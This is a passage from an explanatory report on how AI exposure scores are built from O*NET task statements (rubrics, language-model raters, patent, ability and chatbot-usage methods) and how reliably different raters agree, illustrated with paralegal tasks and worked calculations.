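O*NET's data cleaning may hide some of this variety. The National Research Council describes a check for respondents whose task answers differ from everyone else's. It appears to flag people who mark fewer than half of the tasks as relevant and rate few of them 3 or higher. This is a reasonable way to catch someone who has the wrong questionnaire, but a paralegal who spends all day on property transfers could answer the same way. If O*NET dropped that paralegal, the average would lose one of the specialised jobs that it already represents poorly.

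A precise average can be wrong for a particular office. Suppose 100 paralegals rate the importance of preparing affidavits. Half work on court cases and answer 5, while the other half work on contracts and answer 2. The mean is 3.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.2 to 3.8, although nobody answered 3 or 4. With 400 paralegals split the same way, the interval would be half as wide, but the mean would still differ from every paralegal's answer by 1.5 points.

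A confidence interval shows how precisely O*NET has estimated the average rating, but gives little indication of how far one workplace may be from that average. O*NET acknowledges that it designs its estimates to distinguish between occupations, not to capture every difference between jobs in different industries. It withholds subgroup figures to protect respondents' privacy and because the samples are too small.

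For a decision in one office, a few local answers can be more useful than a large national sample. Suppose offices' average ratings of a paralegal task vary around the national average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the estimate of that average has a standard error of 0.15. A manager who applies the national figure to her office would typically be off by √(0.8² + 0.15²), or 0.81 points. Surveying every paralegal in the country would reduce this only to 0.80. If she instead asks five of her own paralegals, and their answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of their mean is 0.7 ÷ √5, or about 0.31.

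Her five paralegals may share a blind spot, so the national figure is still useful for comparison. If they rate affidavits at 2 and O*NET's mean is 4.5, she should find out whether the office uses affidavits differently or her staff have stopped noticing what can go wrong, and keep the review until she knows.

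## How a task statement becomes an AI exposure score

O*NET's ratings describe work as people do it now. To estimate what AI could do with the same work, researchers must give each task statement a new score. Some have people or language models judge the task, some compare the statement with patents or human abilities, and some count how often people use a chatbot for the task. A high score supports a different conclusion under each method.

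### The 2023 rubric

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) set out the rubric that contains the halving test. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, any software the task mentions, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They were to assume that the model handles only text, takes in at most 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. They then put the task in one of four classes:

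| Class | When a rater chooses it | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model can't halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of personal contact | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time at equal quality | Summarising a medium-length document |
| E2, exposure through added software | The model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time | Collecting all previous cases in an area of law and writing a research memo |
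| E3, exposure through images | The time falls significantly if the worker also has a system that reads and creates images | Reading text from a PDF |

In their analyses, Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2.

The limits on the imagined model are now badly out of date. For example, summarising a document of more than 2,000 words counted as E2 because someone would first have to build software for it. Current chatbots can do this, so a paralegal's task of summarising long contracts would move to E1 even though the work hasn't changed.

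The researchers chose a threshold of one half, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because raters would find it easy to interpret. They also wanted a high bar because they expected real savings to be smaller than raters guessed. When they tried the rubric themselves, applying the threshold was close to judging whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

Output is of "equal quality" if a third party, typically the person who receives it, would not notice or care that a language model had helped. Output can meet this definition and still contain a serious error. If an AI draft gives a client fourteen days to respond to a claim when the real limit is ten, the client has no reason to notice the mistake until the deadline has passed.

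The letter arguably fails the test, since the client would certainly care if she knew, and a rater who expects frequent mistakes of this kind should choose E0. But raters saw only a short description of the work and no output, so they had to guess how often AI would get it wrong. The definition also does not distinguish a drop in quality that leads to an extra phone call from one that loses a case.

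### Who applied the rubric

Eloundou and colleagues produced one set of labels with human raters and another with GPT-4. The human raters were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They labelled all the Detailed Work Activities and a subset of the task statements, and the researchers combined the activity labels into task scores. An early version of GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 task-occupation pairs directly.

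The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For example, executing sales or other financial transactions covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques at a window and online merchants who email confirmations, so a single label can't be right for both. The researchers noticed such cases and collected extra labels where the disagreement was large.

GPT-4 was given the occupation, but its labels are not fully independent of the human ones, because the researchers adjusted its instructions until its answers agreed better with a sample of human labels. They also found that the answers changed with the wording, the order of the instructions and the examples. They treat neither set of labels as the truth. Mouchel and colleagues add that the procedure did not require GPT-4 to give reasons that anyone could inspect. A manager therefore cannot look up why a task got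 E2.

### From labels to occupation scores

Eloundou and colleagues summarise an occupation's labels in three scores. Each is a weighted share of the occupation's tasks, and E2 here includes E3:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha counts only tasks that the language model can speed up by itself. Beta also gives half credit to tasks that added software could speed up, and zeta gives them full credit. In the main version, core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

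Suppose an occupation has four core tasks, labelled E1, E2, E0 and E2, and two supplemental tasks, labelled E1 and E0. Each core task has a weight of 2 and each supplemental task a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 10.

| Label | Weight from core tasks | Weight from supplemental tasks | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| E2 | 2 + 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E0 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The same six labels give the occupation an exposure score of 0.3 under alpha, 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 under beta, and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 under zeta. Across real occupations, scores based on the human labels average 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta.

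Most later work uses beta, so its results depend heavily on the half credit given to E2 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues chose one half to reflect the extra investment that added software requires. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could show whether this is the right number, because it expresses how much a speed-up from software that nobody has built yet should count today. When they recalculated the 2023 scores, the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

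For a single task, beta can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A value of 0.5 means the task was labeled E2, not that AI can do half of it or has a 50 percent chance of doing it. For an occupation, 0.5 could come from tasks that are all E2 or from an even mix of E1 and E0. Paralegals have a score of 0.53 in the 2023 data, which doesn't show whether AI could help a little with all of their work or a great deal with half of it. To find out, a manager would have to check the labels of the individual tasks.

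An E1 label means the raters judged that an average worker with a 2023 chatbot could have done the task in half the time without the recipient objecting. E2 means only that they thought somebody could build software to make this possible.

### Newer ratings by language models

Mouchel and colleagues have rewritten the rubric for the AI systems of 2026. They assume an AI that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but has no special connection to the employer's internal systems. Seven language models with downloadable weights label each task. Each receives relevant news and research passages and must give a written rationale.

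Each model must also divide the task into two to five subtasks and base its label on the bottleneck that takes most of the time. This stops a minor step that AI does well from making the whole task look exposed. But a short step also has little influence on the label, even if mistakes in that step cause the damage. If a paralegal spends three hours assembling an application and two minutes confirming which court has jurisdiction, the assembly determines the label.

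The prompt also gives the models O*NET's ratings of how important it is to be exact in each occupation and how much responsibility workers have for other people's health and safety. But these ratings describe the whole occupation, and the models use them only to judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes, so a task in a high-stakes occupation can still get E1.

Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Terminator Economy*, dropped the time threshold. They asked three small language models how well a combination of language models, image processing and robots could perform each task, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They kept the most common answer, or the lowest if all three differed. For directing a company's support services, the three answers were 4, 4 and 3, so the task scored 4. A high score means the models rated AI as likely to perform the task well,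 which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than whether AI saves time. The score is still a general impression of typical performance, from models that are now very old.

To combine task scores into an occupation score, Colombo and colleagues weight each task by its O*NET relevance, importance and frequency ratings, each divided by its maximum and then multiplied together. This gives rare tasks very little weight. Suppose 90 percent of workers do each of two tasks. The first has the top importance of 5 but the lowest frequency of 1 out of 7, so its weight is 0.9 × 1 × 0.14, or about 0.13. The second has an importance of 3 and a frequency of 6, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.86, or about 0.46. The routine task counts more than three times as much as the rare and important one. This weighting is sensible for estimating how much of a job AI could affect, but it would be a poor way to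 choose which tasks need checking.

### Patents and abilities

Before language models could rate tasks, researchers needed outside evidence of what AI can do, and the economist Michael Webb used patents. As Putka and colleagues describe it, he extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET task statements. A task scores high if pairs like its own appear often in the patents.

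A high score shows that inventors have sought patents for AI that does something described in similar words. It doesn't show that the invention works, that anyone sells it, or that it does the same job. "Review documents" could describe both software that sorts scanned pages by type and a paralegal looking for the one email that undermines a client's story.

Edward Felten and colleagues took a different route in 2021, through the abilities that an occupation requires. They listed ten applications of AI, such as language modelling and image recognition, and asked crowdworkers which of O*NET's 52 abilities each one relates to. Adding up the answers gives every ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is to the occupation and how much of it the work requires:

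occupation score = sum of (ability's exposure × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

This calculation does not use task statements. A high score shows that an occupation relies on abilities, perhaps written comprehension and deductive reasoning, that are related to AI applications. It does not show how exposed any particular task is. Applying the paralegal score to each task on the list would rate drafting a contract and delivering papers by hand as equally exposed.

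### The ILO's index

The International Labour Organization's index covers the tasks in ISCO-08, so it can be used in countries that have no equivalent of O*NET. *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) revised the 2023 version. The index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Much of this evidence comes from Poland, where the researchers had detailed labour data and surveyed workers. International experts then discussed the scores in several rounds, and the researchers used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the ISCO-08 tasks.

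Each task falls into one of four bands, from very low to high exposure. Exposed occupations fall into four levels, called gradients, according to how far generative AI could automate their tasks. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25 percent of the world's workers have a job with some exposure and 3.3 percent have a job at the highest level.

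A high task score means that workers and experts thought generative AI could automate a large part of the task, or that a model imitating their judgement predicted they would. Asking workers improves on the 2023 rubric, whose raters knew AI better than they knew the jobs. But ISCO-08's groups are so broad that the score for the group containing paralegals may not fit paralegals themselves.

### What AI could learn to do

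All of these scores describe AI at one moment, but some tasks that AI does badly today may be easy to train it to do. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) try to identify these tasks. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good results. AI companies now rely heavily on this method to improve their models.

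A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decides whether a task requires a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero, which happens to 43.9 percent of tasks. The model scores the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how reliably someone or something can verify the result
- how cheaply developers can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the AI can observe
- how little the task varies from case to case
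- how short the chain of decisions is
- how often and how precisely feedback arrives
- whether the AI can work through software interfaces
- whether the output is a concrete thing that can be graded

The index rescales the average of the eight scores, S, to run from 0 to 100:

index = (S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

Suppose a paralegal's task of checking citations gets scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The average is 7.75, which converts to an index of 75. To score an occupation, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average the indices of its tasks, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.

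A high score suggests that developers could train AI to do the task by itself with reasonable effort. The researchers consider this a more direct indicator of automation than most exposure scores, which often mix automation with assistance. However, a high score doesn't mean that anyone has done the training yet.

The verification score is probably the most useful number for a manager in any of these indices, because if a program can test whether an answer is right, a person may not need to. But the index averages it with seven other scores, so a task that scores 2 on verification and 9 on everything else gets 79, more than the citation check. Gaps this large are probably rare, since scores on most of the dimensions rise and fall together. Still, verification is one of the two dimensions on which tasks score lowest, and anyone using the index to make decisions about review should look at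 it separately.

Ratings also depend on the occupation. The model rates drafting correspondence differently for a legal secretary, who mostly follows templates, than for a chief executive, whose letters can have strategic consequences. The stakes of a task therefore affect its score, but only as far as they make the task harder to train for.

### Matching conversations to work activities

Companies that run chatbots can look at what people already use them for. But users don't mention O*NET, so someone has to match each conversation to an entry on the list.

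*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, matches about 200,000 American conversations with AI from January to September 2024 to O*NET's 332 Intermediate Work Activities instead of to single tasks. For each conversation, a language model first describes what the user wants and what the AI does, in the style of an O*NET activity. A program ranks the 332 activities by how similar their wording is to these descriptions. The model then goes down the ranking in batches of twenty and labels each activity as a match or not.

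Separating the user's goal from the AI's action is an improvement. If a paralegal asks how to serve papers on a company in another state, her goal is to deliver legal documents, but the AI only explains rules. In 40 percent of conversations, the list of user goals and the list of AI actions had no activities in common. A manager looking for AI output to check needs the list of AI actions, because the list of goals includes work that people still do themselves.

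The matching is only moderately reliable. Tomlinson and colleagues had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the automated method. They attributed the disagreement to unclear boundaries between the activities, which often leave no single right answer.

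An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of the activity in the conversations. An occupation's score is then a sum over its covered activities:

score = sum of (completion rate × scope × weight)

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which, according to a language model, the AI did what the user wanted. Scope is the share in which the AI showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects the activity's importance to the occupation in O*NET. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, then average the two.

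Suppose an occupation has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, so it adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the score. The second has a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.4, so it adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.11. The third falls just short of the threshold and adds nothing, however well the AI handles it. The total is about 0.31. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the threshold so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered. They therefore recommend using the scores to compare occupations, not as absolute amounts.

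A high score for an activity means that people use the chatbot for it fairly often and usually seem to get what they asked for. The score doesn't show who these people are. The data come from a free consumer service, so a tenant asking about an eviction notice may count toward the same activity as a paralegal at work.

### Anthropic's penetration formula

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, matches conversations to single O*NET tasks. A language model works down a tree from broad categories to specific tasks. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined these counts with the 2023 exposure labels, using data from August and November 2025. Mouchel and colleagues write out the resulting score for a task, which Anthropic calls penetration:

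penetration = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [2023 beta of at least 0.5] × automation weight

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The automation weight runs from 0.5, if people use Claude only to assist them, to 1, if all use is automated. If 40 percent of uses are automated, the weight is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7.

The first condition protects users' privacy and removes unreliable small numbers. Its threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic. Above that level, volume makes no difference, so a task with 150 uses can score as high as one with 150,000. Massenkoff and McCrory also split the counts between tasks with very similar wording. If three occupations have nearly identical task statements that attract 240 uses in total, each statement could end up with 80 and score zero.

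Under the second condition, a task labeled E0 can never score, no matter how many people use Claude for it. This excludes little now, since E0 tasks account for only 3 percent of Claude's use, but it could exclude more as AI gets better at tasks that raters ruled out in 2023. The condition also prevents penetration from serving as an independent test of the 2023 labels.

Mouchel and colleagues found a positive score for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match. A zero is hard to interpret because it can mean that AI does the task poorly, that people use another company's product for it, or that the task is too rare to reach a hundred uses.

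The automation weight seems to be the part of the formula closest to human review, but it uses "automated" differently from Putka and colleagues, who call work automated if AI acts without a person's approval. Anthropic classifies the pattern of use, and a log doesn't show what happens to the output afterwards. If a paralegal tells Claude to draft an affidavit and copies the result without further discussion, the use looks automated, though she may then spend an hour comparing the draft with the client's statement. A firm that never checks Claude's output could also have long conversations with Claude that count as assistance.

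*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) lists the three patterns that Anthropic counts as augmentation: learning about something, refining a piece of work together, and validation. Validation typically means that a person asks the AI to check and improve their work, not that a person reviews the AI's work, as the name might suggest. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation made up just over half of conversations in its Claude chatbot, while automated use dominated among businesses that connect their own software to the model.

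High penetration therefore means that people use Claude for a task at work, that raters in 2023 thought this was feasible, and that people often hand the task over to Claude. This is good evidence that there is output someone may need to check, but not that people have found checking unnecessary.

### Where human oversight enters the ratings

The 2023 rubric includes one example in which a person has to stay involved. It gives E2 as the correct label for allergists who prescribe medication, on the grounds that the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, but a human must still use their judgement to make the final decision.

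Raters had no general rule for tasks where a regulation or norm requires or suggests human oversight, judgement or empathy. Eloundou and colleagues did not study the problem rigorously, but they report that both people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling these tasks. If the pattern is real, the labels are least dependable for the tasks that matter most when deciding where to require human review.

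They also write that the need for oversight is hard to predict, especially where AI matches or outperforms people. In law, they expect the value of language models to depend on whether professionals can trust the output without checking the original documents. This treats checking as an obstacle to adoption, which is a reasonable view for economists. Massenkoff and McCrory likewise include human verification steps among the reasons people may not yet use AI for a task it could speed up. Their example is authorising drug refills, which has a beta of 1 but did not appear in Claude's traffic.

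Low use can have other causes, however, so a manager can't work backwards from it to find the tasks that need a person.

None of the definitions behind these scores includes what happens if the output is wrong. A letter confirming a meeting and a letter giving a client her deadline to sue could therefore get the same score.

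## How far exposure scores agree

Even as a measure of time saved, an exposure score helps with a single task only if another competent rater would have scored it about the same. Several research teams have tested this by comparing how people or language models rate the same tasks. In some studies the raters disagree on about a third of the labels, while in others their scores correlate at nearly 0.9. These results are compatible because the studies used different rubrics and different measures of agreement.

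### Agreement on single tasks

The 2023 study had both human and GPT-4 labels. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 66 percent of 2,087 work activities. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. GPT-4 labelled about 45 percent of tasks E0, 41 percent E2 or E3, and 14 percent E1. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 39 percent of the time (0.45² + 0.41² + 0.14²).

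The two sets of labels can differ greatly even for a whole occupation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculate that medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into text, score 0.87 with GPT-4's labels and 0.23 with the human ones. One possible reason is that the raters disagreed about how much the rubric's imagined AI, which could handle only text, would help someone who starts from a recording.

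*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave the 2023 rubric and the same O*NET tasks to three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5). The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and the mean exposure they assigned ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Only the rater had changed, so AI progress can't explain the gap.

For particular occupations the gap can be wider still. Economists are 10 percent exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50 percent according to GPT-5 and 80 percent according to Claude, in figures from the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* One model puts 3 percent of occupations at high risk and another puts 51 percent there, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* (Readers may also meet the range of 14 to 51 percent with a different meaning. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers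 deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, not as an average.)

The choice of model can also change a study's conclusion. When Yin and colleagues related exposure to employment in American counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant.

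Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found much better agreement for their index of what AI could learn through reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 each score 17,951 tasks. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.868 to 0.898 for tasks and 0.965 to 0.971 for occupations.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is in the statistics. Suppose one model estimates that AI would save 48 percent of the time on a task and another estimates 52 percent. Under the 2023 rubric, the first must choose E0 and the second E1, which counts as a complete disagreement even though the estimates are close. A correlation takes that closeness into account and ignores constant differences in level. GLM-5.3 gives higher scores than the other two models, averaging 59.6 on tasks that don't need a physical body, compared with about 52, but this hardly affects the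 correlations.

The reinforcement-learning index also benefits from its scale. It averages eight scores, so a quirk in one has little effect, whereas a rater using the 2023 rubric makes a single choice. One option, E2, depends on whether it is easy to imagine software that would halve the time a task takes, and models' judgments of this differ a great deal. GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in E2 or E3. The seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used, working from an updated rubric, put only 12 to 24 percent there.

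Physical work may account for the largest part of the difference. Each model gives a score of zero to about 43 percent of tasks because they need a body, and pairs of models agree on this decision for 94 to 95 percent of tasks. Given the published averages and standard deviations, if two models agreed perfectly on which tasks are physical but their scores for all other tasks were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The models probably agree somewhat on the other tasks too, but a correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence of agreement about desk work than it seems.

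A comparison between indices shows the same effect. Across occupations, the reinforcement-learning index correlates at 0.91 with the 2023 scores based on GPT-4's labels and at 0.85 with those based on human labels. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks, the correlations fell to 0.38 and −0.10. The two indices measure different things, so they needn't agree closely. But a law firm that consults both would be comparing them mainly on desk work, where they agree least.

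Other indices agree with the 2023 scores to the extent that they measure something similar. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) covers automation more broadly, and its task scores correlate at only 0.54 with GPT-4's across 18,739 tasks. Henseke and colleagues found that their own index correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with measures of generative AI and at −0.58 with a well-known 2017 index of the probability of automation. The label "AI exposure" is therefore too vague a basis for choosing scores.

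Two further studies each had many models rate work on the same rubric. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight models had an average weighted kappa of 0.69, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. They agreed more on the order of tasks than on the level of the scores. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models rate Chinese job advertisements. A single model's ratings of exposure to language models had a reliability of 0.81. Ratings of "human complementarity" were the least reliable, at 0.57, although judging by its name, this is the rating closest to the question of where people are still needed.

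### What changes when only one thing changes

Henseke and colleagues separated the sources of disagreement more carefully than the other studies. They took 44 general work activities from a British survey, such as writing long documents, and paired each with 25 occupation groups, for 1,100 combinations. Nine models from three companies rated each combination for whether AI would save at least a quarter of the time. The models gave a probability for each class instead of choosing one. The researchers then varied one feature of the process at a time and measured how reliably a single rating reproduced the order of the combinations.

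| What varied | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

Running the same model again changes little, so getting the same answer twice from a chatbot is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Switching between versions of Google's model changes the order about as much as switching to another company's model. This is a problem for firms that rely on a commercial chatbot for ratings, since the provider may replace the model between the firm's task reviews.

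Changing what a model was asked to produce affected the ratings more than changing the model. When Henseke and colleagues had a model choose one class under the original 2023 rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its own ratings under the new rubric. Every pair of different models using the new rubric correlated more strongly.

The models' exposure scores differed most in their overall level. Pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. If an employer required human review of AI output in every job scoring above 0.5, the rule would cover almost no one under one model's scores and more than a third of the workforce under another's.

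Changing the definition of exposure has a similar effect. Raising the required time saving from a quarter to a half cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent. The order of the ratings stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Seven models and the 2023 scores

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much an index's design affects its results. They had seven models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs twice, once with only the rubric and basic information about the task and occupation, and once with news passages, O*NET ratings and step-by-step instructions added as context.

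The researchers then combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a simple average, and the other, called calibration, gave more weight to models whose ratings best matched how people use Claude. The table shows how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under each combination.

| | Simple average | Calibrated to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
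| With context | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

The 2023 scores give 36.2 million exposed workers, so the new index can show either more or fewer, depending on its design. Context lowers the scores but doesn't improve the models' ability to identify which tasks people use Claude for. Calibration lowers them further because most tasks have no recorded Claude usage, so the model that gives the lowest scores is the best match. That model, Qwen3, received 51 percent of the weight, and two of the others received none.

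The counts of exposed workers depend even more on how much credit is given for software that nobody has built yet. Raising that credit from none to full increases the 2023 count from 5.5 million to 74.1 million workers, and the count for the calibrated index with context from 8.6 million to 45.0 million. The calibrated index gives a higher count than the 2023 scores when unbuilt software gets no credit, but a lower count when it gets half or full credit.

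Some occupations moved a long way between the 2023 scores and the calibrated index with context:

| Occupation | 2023 score | Calibrated score with context |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The exposure score for court reporting fell from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21 in Mouchel and colleagues' index. AI did not get worse at court reporting in that time, so the fall must come from how the raters judged the work. The new index generally gives lower scores to work that requires someone to be present in real time and higher scores to work with documents. The rise for paralegals could reflect better AI, a different rubric, different raters or all three. All three changed between the two sets of scores, so Mouchel and colleagues' comparison can't separate their effects.

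A manager needs to know whether the ratings of individual tasks changed, so the next table compares the 2023 labels with the calibrated scores, converted back into classes.

| 2023 label | Now E0 | Now E2 or E3 | Now E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| E2 | 41.2% | 40.8% | 18.0% |
| E1 | 21.2% | 43.5% | 35.3% |

Overall, 65 percent of the labels stayed the same, which is close to the agreement between GPT-4 and people in 2023. But most of the matches are tasks that both indices label E0. Only about a third of the tasks labelled E1 in 2023 are still E1, and a fifth are now E0. Among lawyers' tasks, preparing briefs and filing appeals went from E2 to E1, while presenting cases to judges and juries went from E2 to E0. Both changes seem reasonable.

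This doesn't show that the new labels are better. Calibration pulls scores down, which exaggerates the moves toward E0. The seven models are also fairly small and were judging what larger systems can do, which may have made their labels too cautious. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that no outside humans have validated the labels. They propose having people with experience in each occupation label a random sample of disputed tasks, which would be more useful than adding another model.

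### Usage as a check

Records of how people use AI are only a limited check on which scores are right, because few tasks have a positive score for Claude usage and a zero can have several causes.

Anthropic's usage score is also partly circular, because its filter removes every task labelled E0 in 2023. The score therefore cannot be used to check whether any of those labels was wrong, and they cover about 44 percent of tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) does not treat this kind of hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption, for the same reason.

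This filter has a large effect. Suppose someone picks one task with recorded usage and one without, both at random, and guesses that the task with the higher exposure score is the one people use Claude for. With the 2023 scores, the guess would be right about 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If both tasks come from those that passed the filter, the figure falls to 54 percent, barely better than chance. With the versions of the new index, it is 64 to 67 percent, so the guess is wrong about a third of the time, but the index does contain some information about which exposed tasks people bring to Claude.

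Henseke and colleagues checked the exposure ratings without relying on the 2023 labels. They matched 630 groups of Claude conversations to their 44 work activities and compared activities within each occupation group. Activities with higher exposure ratings had more conversations, and this held for all nine models. This is good evidence that the ratings are broadly right about which kinds of work people bring to AI, but 44 general activities are too coarse to confirm the label on a particular task.

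Usage data are better for finding tasks where a low score misleads. Mouchel and colleagues found 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude usage, and their calibrated index rates 304 of them as unexposed. In one of these 304 tasks, critical care nurses document patients' medical histories and assessments. Nurses may use AI for the writing even if it doesn't halve the time the whole task takes. A hospital that reviewed AI output only in tasks labelled as exposed would miss these notes.

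### Averages and single tasks

Most researchers use exposure scores to compare occupations. Averaging over an occupation's tasks removes much of the error in the labels, but that error remains when the decision is about a single task.

Suppose each of a paralegal's 20 tasks has a 64 percent chance of getting the right label. A wrong label is off by 0.5, and the errors are independent and balanced between too high and too low. The typical error for one task is √(0.36 × 0.5²), or 0.30. If all tasks count equally, the typical error in the occupation's score is

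0.30 ÷ √20 = 0.067

The occupation's score would usually be quite close to the truth, even though an average of seven of the 20 labels would be wrong.

Averaging over more tasks doesn't reduce errors that affect all tasks in the same direction. If the rater also scores tasks 0.1 too high on average, the typical error in the occupation's score becomes √(0.1² + 0.067²), or 0.12. With 200 tasks it would still be 0.10.

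In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's results, correlations between models' scores rise from just under 0.9 for tasks to about 0.97 for occupations, as they should if many errors cancel out in averaging. But averaging barely reduces the gap between GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM-5.3 scores tasks 4.4 points higher on average, and occupations 4.1 points higher.

An economist estimating how exposed paralegals are can accept seven wrong labels if the errors balance out. A law firm using the labels to decide what to check can't, because checking routine letters unnecessarily doesn't make up for an error in a court filing that nobody checked.

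The firm could average over raters instead. Henseke and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + error typical of one rater + error specific to that rater and task

Averaging several models' ratings reduces the last two errors. In the nine-model study, a single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the nine-model average had a reliability of 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. A firm could do this cheaply for its own list of tasks. The tasks on which models disagree would also be worth showing to someone who knows the work.

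However, adding more models doesn't reduce the error they share, and the size of that error can't be estimated from the ratings. Language models have probably learned from many of the same articles about what AI can do, so they may share misconceptions. If every model overestimates how well AI summarises witness statements, their average rating will be reliable but too high. The figure of 0.96 means only that a similar panel would probably give nearly the same answer.

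### What stays stable

Most of these changes have little effect on the rank order of occupations. The calibrated index with context and the 2023 scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 when unbuilt software gets half or full credit, and 0.86 when it gets a quarter. In the nine-model study, every model ranked physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities, and writing and reading long documents near the top.

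The order is much less stable when only direct exposure counts, with no credit for unbuilt software. The rank correlation between the two indices then falls to 0.54. This may help explain why Northwestern University describes the rankings in the study by Yin and colleagues as barely correlated, while other researchers find good agreement. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor refers to "high direct exposure", which suggests that at least some of the comparisons leave out unbuilt software.

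A stable ranking of occupations can help a large employer decide where to look first. Paralegals are near the top of almost any recent index, so a company with both paralegals and warehouse staff can sensibly start with the paralegals.

The order of tasks within an occupation is probably less stable. The high correlations come from samples that range from lifting boxes to analysing data, and raters can easily agree that AI helps more with the analysis. A paralegal's tasks are much more alike, so raters who make errors of the same size would have more trouble ranking them, just as O*NET's analysts had trouble ranking occupations on an ability that nearly every job needs.

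### Scores that have aged

The most widely used labels describe AI systems that are now more than three years old. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the labels as measuring what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use them for 923 occupations in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses them as its main measure. Mouchel and colleagues think researchers still rely on them partly because nobody designed the 2023 study to be repeated.

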